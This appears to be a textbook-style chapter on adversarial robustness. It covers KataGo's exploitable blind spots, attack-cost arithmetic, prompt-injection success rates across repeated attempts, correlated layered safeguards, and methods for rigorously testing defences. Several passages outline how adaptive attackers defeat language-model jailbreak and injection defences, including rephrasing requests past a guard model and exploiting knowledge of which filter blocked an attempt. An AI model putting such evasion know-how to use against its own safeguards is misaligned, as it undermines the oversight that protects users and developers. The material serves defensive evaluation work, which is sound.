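A partial defence blocks some of the attacks that work, but attack remains possible unless all of them are blocked. Suppose 100 attacks work, at costs of $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $100,000. Blocking the 99 most expensive leaves the minimum cost of attack at $1,000, while blocking only the ten cheapest raises it to $11,000. The share of attacks blocked is therefore a poor measure of how much a defence protects.

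The attacker can usually also adapt after the defence is in place. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that plants instructions in the data that software agents read, searches for wordings that get past the installed defence. If the developer retrains a detector on those wordings, the attacker can repeat the search against the new detector. The most robust defences in its tests were CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the values in an agent's actions may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

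### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The fullest record of attack and defence comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. One later version plays above human level with 64 visits per move, where a visit is roughly one position examined.

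Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but could query KataGo's network during training. Each adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

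The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule to KataGo against harmful passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

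Wang and colleagues repeated the training against KataGo patched with the rule against early passes, and found a different attack after 2,223 GPU-days. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with sample games, shows how this "cyclic" attack works. The adversary builds a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the adversary then encircles the ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save its stones, but it typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. The patch raised the compute needed to train an attack about a hundredfold, although part of the extra training went into beating KataGo with search.

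More search lowered the cyclic adversary's win rate against KataGo from 97% at 4,096 visits per move to 72%, over 50 games, at ten million. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. Training it took thousands of GPU-days, 14% as much compute as training KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate, but a person can use its strategy without help from any program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online in more than 90% of games.

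### Three attempts to fix it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

The first defence was positional adversarial training, which KataGo's developer had already begun. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions from December 2023 and May 2024. One of their adversaries learned an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

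The second defence was iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Each new version beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits.

The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this makes it misjudge the safety of large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against this program.

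The table shows how each defence performed. The last column is the total compute used to produce the adversary, including the earlier adversaries it was developed from, divided by the total compute used to produce the victim.

| Defence | Win rate of known attacks | New attack | Its win rate (victim's visits) | Attacker's compute as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional, December 2023 | 0% | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
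| Positional, December 2023 | 0% | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Positional, May 2024 | 0% for the gift attack (512), 3% for the cyclic one above (4,096) | Larger cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Iterated | Under 5% (256) | Cyclic, from the ninth-round adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Iterated | Under 5% (256) | Cyclic, from an early adversary | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
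| Iterated | Under 5% (256) | Cyclic, from the original adversary | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

Every defence stopped nearly all the attacks used in its training, but new adversaries beat every defence. Most of the new attacks were still cyclic and differed mainly in the size and shape of the stones inside the ring. A person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against all. The hardened networks apparently learned to recognise particular shapes but not the general danger.

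### Two ways to count the attacker's compute

Tseng and colleagues also found that attacking took 18 times as much compute as defending. The shares in the table make attacks seem to need little compute, but those shares have a different denominator from this ratio.

The ninth-round adversary used 7,337 GPU-days, 26% of the 28,296 used for its victim. Most of the victim's total, 21,681 GPU-days, went into KataGo's original training. The rest includes the adversaries of the first eight rounds. Over all nine rounds, the hardening steps took only 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. An attack therefore takes less compute than building a superhuman player but more than hardening one against a known attack.

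An attacker who starts from someone else's adversary needs much less compute than either total suggests. Fine-tuning the larger cyclic attack took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train its victim. The transformer's 467% is misleadingly high because its victim had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the adversary's total includes 2,223 GPU-days for the original attack. The fine-tuning itself took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's training compute.

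*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the new attacks as harder to find than attacks on undefended KataGo. This is mainly true when the victim searches deeply. With a shallower search of 256 visits, the final iterated victim lost over 60% of games to one adversary after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit undefended KataGo.

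Three of the new attacks, including the gift attack, became less effective as the victim searched more. The other two won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Training against a deeper search also takes more compute, because each practice game takes longer. Going from 256 to 1,024 visits increased the compute slightly more than fourfold.

More search still does not guarantee safety. The ninth-round adversary never trained against a defender using more than 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games against one using 65,536. An attacker can also still succeed after its progress stalls. The original adversary made little headway for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The defender also has to run the extra search on every move, whether or not anyone is attacking.

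### The same pattern outside Go

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders in the game StarCraft II to make other agents fail without fighting them. On one map, retraining the victims against bystanders whose policies were fixed raised the victims' win rate from 0% to 80% under attack, but lowered it from 95% to 35% when there was no attack. On a simpler map, victims with a defence called PATROL won 82% of games under attack, but 38% after the attackers changed the number of bystanders and retrained them.

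A defence can also add attacks to the set S as well as remove them, because attackers can target the defence itself. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had coding agents attack and defend the software of a simulated humanoid robot as it walked three metres. In the fifth and sixth of eight generations, the attackers shifted towards attacking the new defence. The experiment was a single run, so the timing may mean little.

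### When an attack pays

Raising the cost of attack can be enough if the attacker wants money. Suppose finding the attack costs F, each use costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each success earns V. Against N targets, the attack pays on average when

NpV > F + Nc

If pV is greater than c, the attacker needs more than F/(pV − c) targets to profit. With F = $50,000, c = $10, p = 0.8 and V = $500, each use earns $390 on average after its own cost, so the attacker needs at least 129 targets. The table changes one of these four values at a time.

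| Change | Targets needed |
|---|---|
| None | 129 |
| Finding the attack costs four times as much | 513 |
| Each use costs four times as much | 139 |
| The success rate halves to 40% | 264 |
| The success rate falls to 2% | No number is enough |
| The attacker copies a published attack for $1,000 | 3 |

A higher F only raises the number of targets an attacker needs. A fourfold increase in that number hardly matters to an attacker who can reach a million identical robots. Lowering the success rate far enough makes the attack unprofitable for any number of targets, because each use then earns no more than it costs.

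Only the first attacker has to pay F in full. At an assumed $20 per GPU-day, the original cyclic attack on KataGo cost about $44,000, and fine-tuning it against the May 2024 version cost about $5,900. A Go player who copies the moves by hand pays nothing for computing.

The model fits fraud better than sabotage. Someone who wants one particular car to crash has a single target, and with the original numbers the attack is worthwhile if the crash is worth more than about $62,500 to them. Quadrupling F raises that threshold to about $250,000, which would deter some people but not a wealthy or state-funded attacker.

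### Repeated attempts

A low success rate protects a target only if the attacker cannot keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.01, the attacker has a 10% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and a 63% chance after 100. Cutting the probability to 0.001 means that the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to make the extra 900. Query limits help by making extra attempts harder.

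Attack attempts are rarely independent. The table compares measured success rates for planted instructions (prompt injection) with the rates expected if attempts were independent, calculated from the success rate of a single attempt. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures are for an agent that operates a graphical interface without added safeguards, and come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

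| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.7% |

The measured rates are lower because some test cases are much harder to attack than others. After ten failures, the test case is probably a hard one, so the next attempt is less likely than average to succeed. A simple model closely reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures. If 37% of the test cases resist every attempt and each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time, the overall rates are 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%. Three data points cannot show that any test case is invulnerable, because many cases with very low success rates would produce similar numbers.

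Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, as the Go adversaries did over millions of training steps. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a real attacker can achieve.

Newer models are considerably more resistant to prompt injection. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and in 2.0% against Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. These results come from Anthropic's own documents and apply only to the attacks tested. Simon Willison made the same point in June about another run of 6,000 failed attempts (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). He accepted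 that training had made injection much harder, but he would still not deploy a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

An attack's success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, added safeguards only lowered the rate of success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

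### Why layers can fail together

Developers often stack several defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters let through attacks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that the same attack passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each let through 10% of attacks let through 1% together if their failures are independent. With ρ = 0.5 they let through 5.5%, and with ρ = 1 the second filter adds nothing.

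*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small public language model from 2023. The attack recombined stock sentences around each of 100 harmful requests to get the model to answer, and it adapted to whichever safeguard was in place. Without safeguards, it succeeded 74% of the time. A separate guard model that classifies requests and answers cut this to 3%, and a safeguard that runs altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote cut it to 65%. The other five made no clear difference.

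The researchers then attacked the safeguards as a stack. The guard model was so strong that it hid the effect of the others, so they also tested the other six without it. These six together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. If the stack had failed only on the requests where all six had failed separately, it would have let through 47%.

Multiplying the six separate failure rates would have given a predicted combined failure rate of about 14%, which is far too low, mainly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. Some requests are hard to get answered even without safeguards, so every safeguard appears to have blocked them.

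Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the safeguards to share weaknesses because they all protect the same network. The failures were correlated, at 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs that did not include the guard model. But two independent runs of the attack on the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. The study therefore shows that the safeguards do not fail independently, but not that their designs share a particular flaw.

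A second kind of attack exposed a weakness in the guard model, which had been the best layer. This attack used a language model to rewrite its prompts based on the target's replies. It tried about 24 prompts per request instead of 720, and it did far worse than the first attack against most of the safeguards. Against the guard model, however, it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack, because it rephrased requests to look harmless. A developer who had chosen the guard model based on the first test would have underestimated the second attack's success rate about sixfold.

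The layers also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8. The separate tests predicted that the full stack would refuse 60, but it refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. These exact numbers apply to an old model with a particular set of safeguards, and most of the comparisons were uninformative on a second model that refuses more readily. But on that model too, the six-layer stack let through more attacks than the separate tests predicted, 6.3% rather than 1.3%.

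A stack of defences is even weaker if the attacker can tell which one blocked an attempt. Suppose two independent filters each let through 1% of attempts. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 10,000 attempts to pass both. If the attacker can see which filter blocked each attempt and can work on each separately, about 100 attempts per filter may be enough, or 200 in all. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work that defeated a series of safeguards one at a time in this way. A developer can make this harder by returning the same refusal whichever filter blocked the request.

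### What partial defences are good for

Partial defences stop attackers who cannot adapt. In the same study, a filter that flags improbable text blocked every prompt containing a known attack string and none of the fluent prompts written to evade the filter. The filter is useless against a skilled attacker, but it stops the many people who only copy attacks they find online, with few drawbacks.

Partial defences also delay attackers. After KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training, one attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little effort compared with finding a new one. The 18-fold difference in compute favours the defender if the developer learns of each attack quickly and every attacker has to start a new search after each update. It favours the attacker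 if the attack stays secret or if the attacker wants only one success.

Time is most useful when combined with detection. If each use of an attack has a 1% chance of exposing it, and the developer blocks it once exposed, the attacker gets 100 uses on average. In the cost model, these earn $39,000, less than the $50,000 spent on finding the attack. If the search cost F is four times as high, detecting one use in 500 is enough to make the attack unprofitable. A higher search cost and a mediocre detector can therefore together deter an attacker whom neither would deter alone.

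A defence may also make attacks easier to recognise. One adversary trained against hardened KataGo formed nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original attack varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the hardening left fewer weaknesses to exploit, forcing the adversary into a narrower strategy. A monitor could look for that shape, although a new attack might avoid it.

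The case against partial defences is that they can degrade a policy and mislead its developer. The StarCraft victims lost most of their ordinary performance when retrained, and the seven-layer stack made a language model almost unusable. A defence that makes flaws harder for attackers to find also makes them harder for honest testers to find, so a lack of known attacks may mean only that searching is difficult. The developer may then give the policy more authority than its worst-case behaviour justifies.

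Making attacks harder is enough when each failure does limited, reversible damage, attackers gain little from each success, and the developer can detect and block an attack before it spreads. A sorting robot that occasionally drops a parcel fits this description. Making attacks harder is not enough if a single action by the policy could kill someone, or if the policy runs on thousands of identical machines that the developer cannot update quickly. In those cases, the developer needs to limit what the policy can do even when an attack succeeds, for example with a separate controller that caps speed and force.

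### Why this is not like encryption

Encryption also makes attacks impractical rather than impossible, since anyone can try every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer that tries a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one. Each extra bit doubles that time and adds almost no work for the user.

Tseng and colleagues define a policy's robustness as the least compute with which anyone could train an adversary that beats it at a given rate. Every successful attack sets an upper limit on that amount, but no experiment can establish a lower limit, because nobody can try every way of training an adversary. In Go, the compute used to train the victim is an upper limit even if the defender has never seen an attack, because someone could use the same amount to train an equal, which would win half the games. An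 attacker with the weights can skip that training by copying the victim.

Cryptographers have no unconditional proof that their standard ciphers are hard to break either. They rely on decades of failed public attacks and on an enormous gap between the computing power the best known attack needs and what any attacker could obtain. For KataGo, that gap closed within months of each patch. Certificates provide a kind of lower limit on the effort an attack needs, since no amount of computing can defeat a valid one within its perturbation budget, but no one has produced a certificate that covers an opponent's free choice of moves in a game as large as Go.

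## How should a claim of robustness be tested?

A tester can check a claim about natural perturbations by sampling, because the claim concerns an average. A claim about adversaries covers every attack within a budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, so the tester has to try to break the policy and report how hard they tried.

### Counting failures in random trials

For natural perturbations, the tester first writes down the distribution: which disturbances occur, how strong they are, how often they occur and in which scenes. The tester then draws independent trials from this distribution and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

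p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure raises this limit to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. A robot arm that passes 3,000 trials with camera noise might still fail every time in fog, and those trials don't measure how it would perform against an optimised patch.

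The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a test repeats each of 30 scenes 100 times, and the scene largely determines whether the arm succeeds. The evidence is then closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the limit is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

Choosing a policy after seeing the test results weakens the evidence that it is robust. A policy with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one does so. The developer should therefore test the chosen policy again on fresh trials.

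Confirming a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of trials. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker for whom one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To justify selling the car, the company has to show that the car crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the formula above, that takes about 300 million miles of test driving without a crash.

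### Finding rare failures faster

Uesato and colleagues proposed training a network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous, so that testers can concentrate on those. A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from the policy's own training, when it failed more often. To find a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions at random, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats.

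The experiments used a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find one failure (the median for five agents) and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | One failure, random testing | One failure, learned search | Failure rate, random testing | Failure rate, learned sampling |
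|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

A tester who ran about 300,000 random episodes, as many as the humanoid had trained for, would still have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no failure. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a failure, while the learned search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

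The method assumes that the finished policy fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. Replaying the starting conditions that caused failures in training was less reliable. It found no failures in one humanoid agent because the agent had learned to handle those conditions, though it still had other weaknesses.

Learned search exaggerates the failure rate because it looks for trouble. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to conditions that the tester has oversampled. Let P(x) be the usual probability of a starting condition x, and Q(x) its probability in the test. If cᵢ is 1 when trial i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

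p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Suppose that 1% of a robot arm's episodes start with the bottle at the edge of the table, and that the arm fails in 10% of these and in no others, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester runs 1,000 trials, half of them from the edge. Each edge trial has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so 50 failures give an estimate of 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. Random testing would need about 53,000 trials to be as precise.

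The estimate is correct on average for any Q that can produce every kind of failure, but a poor choice of Q makes it erratic. In the example, trials away from the edge have a weight of 1.98, so a single unexpected failure among them would triple the estimate to about 0.3%. If the tester had drawn only 1% of trials from there, such a failure would have a weight of 99 and would probably not appear in the test. Estimating a rate took many more episodes than finding one failure because the sample has to cover all the ways the policy fails.

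A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share λ of the trials from the original distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 1/λ. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this to estimate very low error rates in language models. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does it to bound, with high confidence, the chance of failure from a given set of starting states.

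In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested policies for a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, on uneven ground. The original policy failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes, so random testing would take about 2,800 episodes to produce one failure. The researchers instead ran about 120,000 episodes, favoring terrain that a learned model rated as risky, and estimated that their improved system failed 1.5 times in 10,000.

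They also ran 50 weighted trials of a physical arm putting a banana on a plate. The weights were so unequal that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials gave only about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones. The reported intervals leave out uncertainty from training the risk model. They used the same model to choose scenes for both training and testing, so a danger it failed to detect would have been rare in both.

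All these methods still measure an average over conditions that could arise by chance. An attacker can create conditions that would almost never arise that way, such as a pattern optimised against one policy.

### Trying to break the policy

The worst performance seen in an attack test is only an upper limit on worst-case robustness, because an untried attack may do more damage. No confidence interval can cover untried attacks, since the attacks a tester thinks of are not a random sample of all possible attacks. A certificate, where one exists, gives a lower limit.

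Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out how to make such tests as informative as possible. They wrote mainly about image classifiers, but their advice adapts readily to policies:

1. Fix the threat model, precisely enough for an experiment to refute the claim. An attack that exceeds the budget may reveal a serious weakness, but it does not refute the claim.
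2. Tell the attacker how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out from queries. Noise drawn afresh for each frame qualifies. A fixed random offset added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.
3. Try several kinds of search, such as gradients, queries, transfer from a substitute, and an adversary trained over whole episodes. Two near-identical gradient attacks count as one. The attack used to train the policy should never be the only one in the test.
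4. Increase the effort until the results level off. If doubling the number of search steps makes the attack more successful, the search had not finished.
5. Run controls. Random perturbations of the same size, and matched controls like those in the patch-removal experiment, show how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice. Attacking an undefended policy checks that the attack itself works.
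6. Freeze the final policy and train the attacker again from there. Any later change to the policy or its filters calls for another round.

Results that level off are not proof that the search has finished, as the original Go adversary's late breakthrough against hardened KataGo showed.

Giving an attacker the details of a defence achieves little if the attacker then runs a standard attack with its default settings. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the researchers instead read how each defence worked, guessed why it might fail, wrote a new objective for the attack to optimise, and revised it after each attempt. They also warned that although a successful attack shows that the original test was inadequate, the technique behind the defence may still have some merit.

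The result can also depend on how a tester combines attacks. An attacker who picks the best attack for each starting position can do more damage than one who uses the same attack for all of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an input as robust only if it withstands every attack. Because episodes vary by chance, a tester of policies should choose the best attack for each position on one set of runs and measure the damage on another.

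### When gradients mislead the tester

Some defences stop gradient attacks without removing the failures those attacks are designed to find. Suppose a designer rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the image reaches a robot arm's policy. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and a gradient attack fails because it has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change can push pixels to the next level and may fool the policy as easily as it would without the rounding.

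An attacker who knows about the rounding can work around it. They run the image through the real rounding step, but calculate the gradient as though that step had left the image unchanged. This gradient is approximate, but it is often good enough to find a failure after many updates to the image.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three causes of misleading gradients. Operations such as rounding can make gradients zero or wrong. Randomness in the defence can make them vary between calculations, which attackers can overcome by averaging over many draws. Very long chains of computation can make them vanish or grow out of control. The researchers studied nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and new attacks defeated six completely and one partly.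 One of the other two was adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy, consistent with its original claims.

They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does more damage than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights does more damage than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss.
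- A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful.

These signs show that something is wrong with the attack, but the defence may not be the cause. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a query attack beat a gradient attack on π₀-FAST, which matches the second sign, but the query attack also searched picture codes instead of pixels. A gradient attack on the same codes did just as well, so misleading gradients probably didn't cause the difference.

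The third sign needs adjusting for policies. An attacker with no limits can replace a classifier's image with a picture of something else, so every classifier should fail. But a policy that makes little use of its observations, like the coin-tossing policy in the three-room example, may still get a good return under such an attack. A better check is whether the unlimited attack does at least as much damage as a blank image, since the attacker could have chosen that image.

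A defence can show none of the five signs and still be unsound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network. It passed the five-sign test even though its apparent robustness came mainly from misleading gradients.

Researchers continued to miss misleading gradients long after 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a newer defence for image classifiers and found that two existing tests would have exposed the problem. One was to plot the quantity that the attack tries to increase or reduce, at points around an image. The plot was full of spikes, where a gradient search would get stuck. Holding the defence's random choices constant made the plot much smoother.

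### The same policies under better attacks

Attacks on reinforcement-learning policies improved quickly between 2020 and 2021, and policies that had seemed robust did worse against each stronger attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD, an attack with two parts. The "director" learns by reinforcement learning which action to push the victim policy towards at each step. The "actor" then uses the victim's gradients to find the permitted change to the observation that best pushes it towards that action.

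This division makes the learning problem much smaller when observations are images. The trained adversaries of Zhang and colleagues had to learn to output a value for every number in the observation, whereas PA-AD's director chooses among at most 18 actions in an Atari game.

In Pong, the undisturbed agent won by 21 points, the largest possible margin. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent still won by 20 points against an adversary trained with the earlier method, but lost by 21 against PA-AD. Both adversaries trained for the same number of steps. The earlier method can find the best attack in theory, but it did not come close here. A tester who relied on it would have concluded that the agent was almost unaffected.

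Sun and colleagues also attacked policies trained to resist attacks. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes. "Penalty" is the 2020 training method of Zhang and colleagues, and "ATLA" is the strongest version of their 2021 method. For each robot, every attack had the same perturbation budget.

| Robot and training | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action (2020) | Robust SARSA (2020) | Adversary trained over episodes (2021) | PA-AD (2021) |
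|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, penalty | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper, ATLA | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d, penalty | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah, penalty | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
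| Ant, penalty | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |

The Robust SARSA attack pushes the policy towards actions with a low estimate of future reward. PA-AD reduced the return of each of the eight policies more than any other attack tested. The Ant policy trained with ATLA kept at least 70% of its return under the earlier attacks, but only 4% under PA-AD. Random noise had almost no effect on that policy, so a test with noise alone would have made it look fully robust.

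The older trained adversary sometimes did more damage than PA-AD. When Sun and colleagues trained policies in alternation with PA-AD, their Hopper policy earned a return of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the older adversary. Testing it only with PA-AD would have overstated its worst-case return by about two-thirds. An ordinary HalfCheetah policy also did worse under the older adversary, with a return of −660 compared with −356 under PA-AD.

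The defended policies were compared by average return across all the attacks, which is a poor measure of worst-case robustness. The Ant policy trained with the penalty averaged 2,855 even though one of the attacks, PA-AD, made it run backwards. An attacker will use the attack that works best, and a developer could raise the average by adding weak attacks to the test.

### Twelve defences for language models

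*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) similarly retested 12 published defences of language models against jailbreaks and planted instructions, and found even larger gaps. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. They had usually tested them on a fixed collection of known attacks, or with general-purpose attacks that used little computing power and were not adapted to the defence.

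The researchers searched for attacks by following gradients, by training a language model with reinforcement learning to write them, and by repeatedly varying attacks and selecting the most promising. They also used a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the automated method that seemed most likely to work, then checked by hand that the successful attacks had not just fooled the scoring program.

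| Type of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for both |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for all three |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
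| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1%. Knowing how a defence works can make attacks more successful. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

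On a selected subset of cases, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because a case counts as a success if any one of hundreds of people succeeded. It still shows that an automated attack can miss failures that people find, so a test of a language-model agent should include both human and automated attacks.

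The figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. None of the defences restricts the use of untrusted data as CaMeL does. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist planted instructions much better. The results still show that low success rates on known attacks did not predict how these defences would perform against attackers who adapted to them.

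### How much should the attacker be allowed to spend?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power. One objection is that few real attackers have that much, so a developer may spend money and degrade a policy's ordinary performance to stop attacks that nobody would carry out. Carlini and colleagues partly accept this objection and recommend limiting what an attacker can change, since no defence could withstand someone free to alter the network's weights.

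If a tester limits the attacker's search to an hour, a low success rate may only mean that an hour was too short. Nasr and colleagues say they aimed to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack requires, as it does in encryption, but not when a day on ordinary processors is enough to overcome the defence.

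Carlini and colleagues point out that searching hard for failures is useful even when nobody intends to attack, because random trials can easily miss very rare failures. If a determined search within a set of conditions finds no failure, that is some evidence that chance will not produce one under those conditions either.

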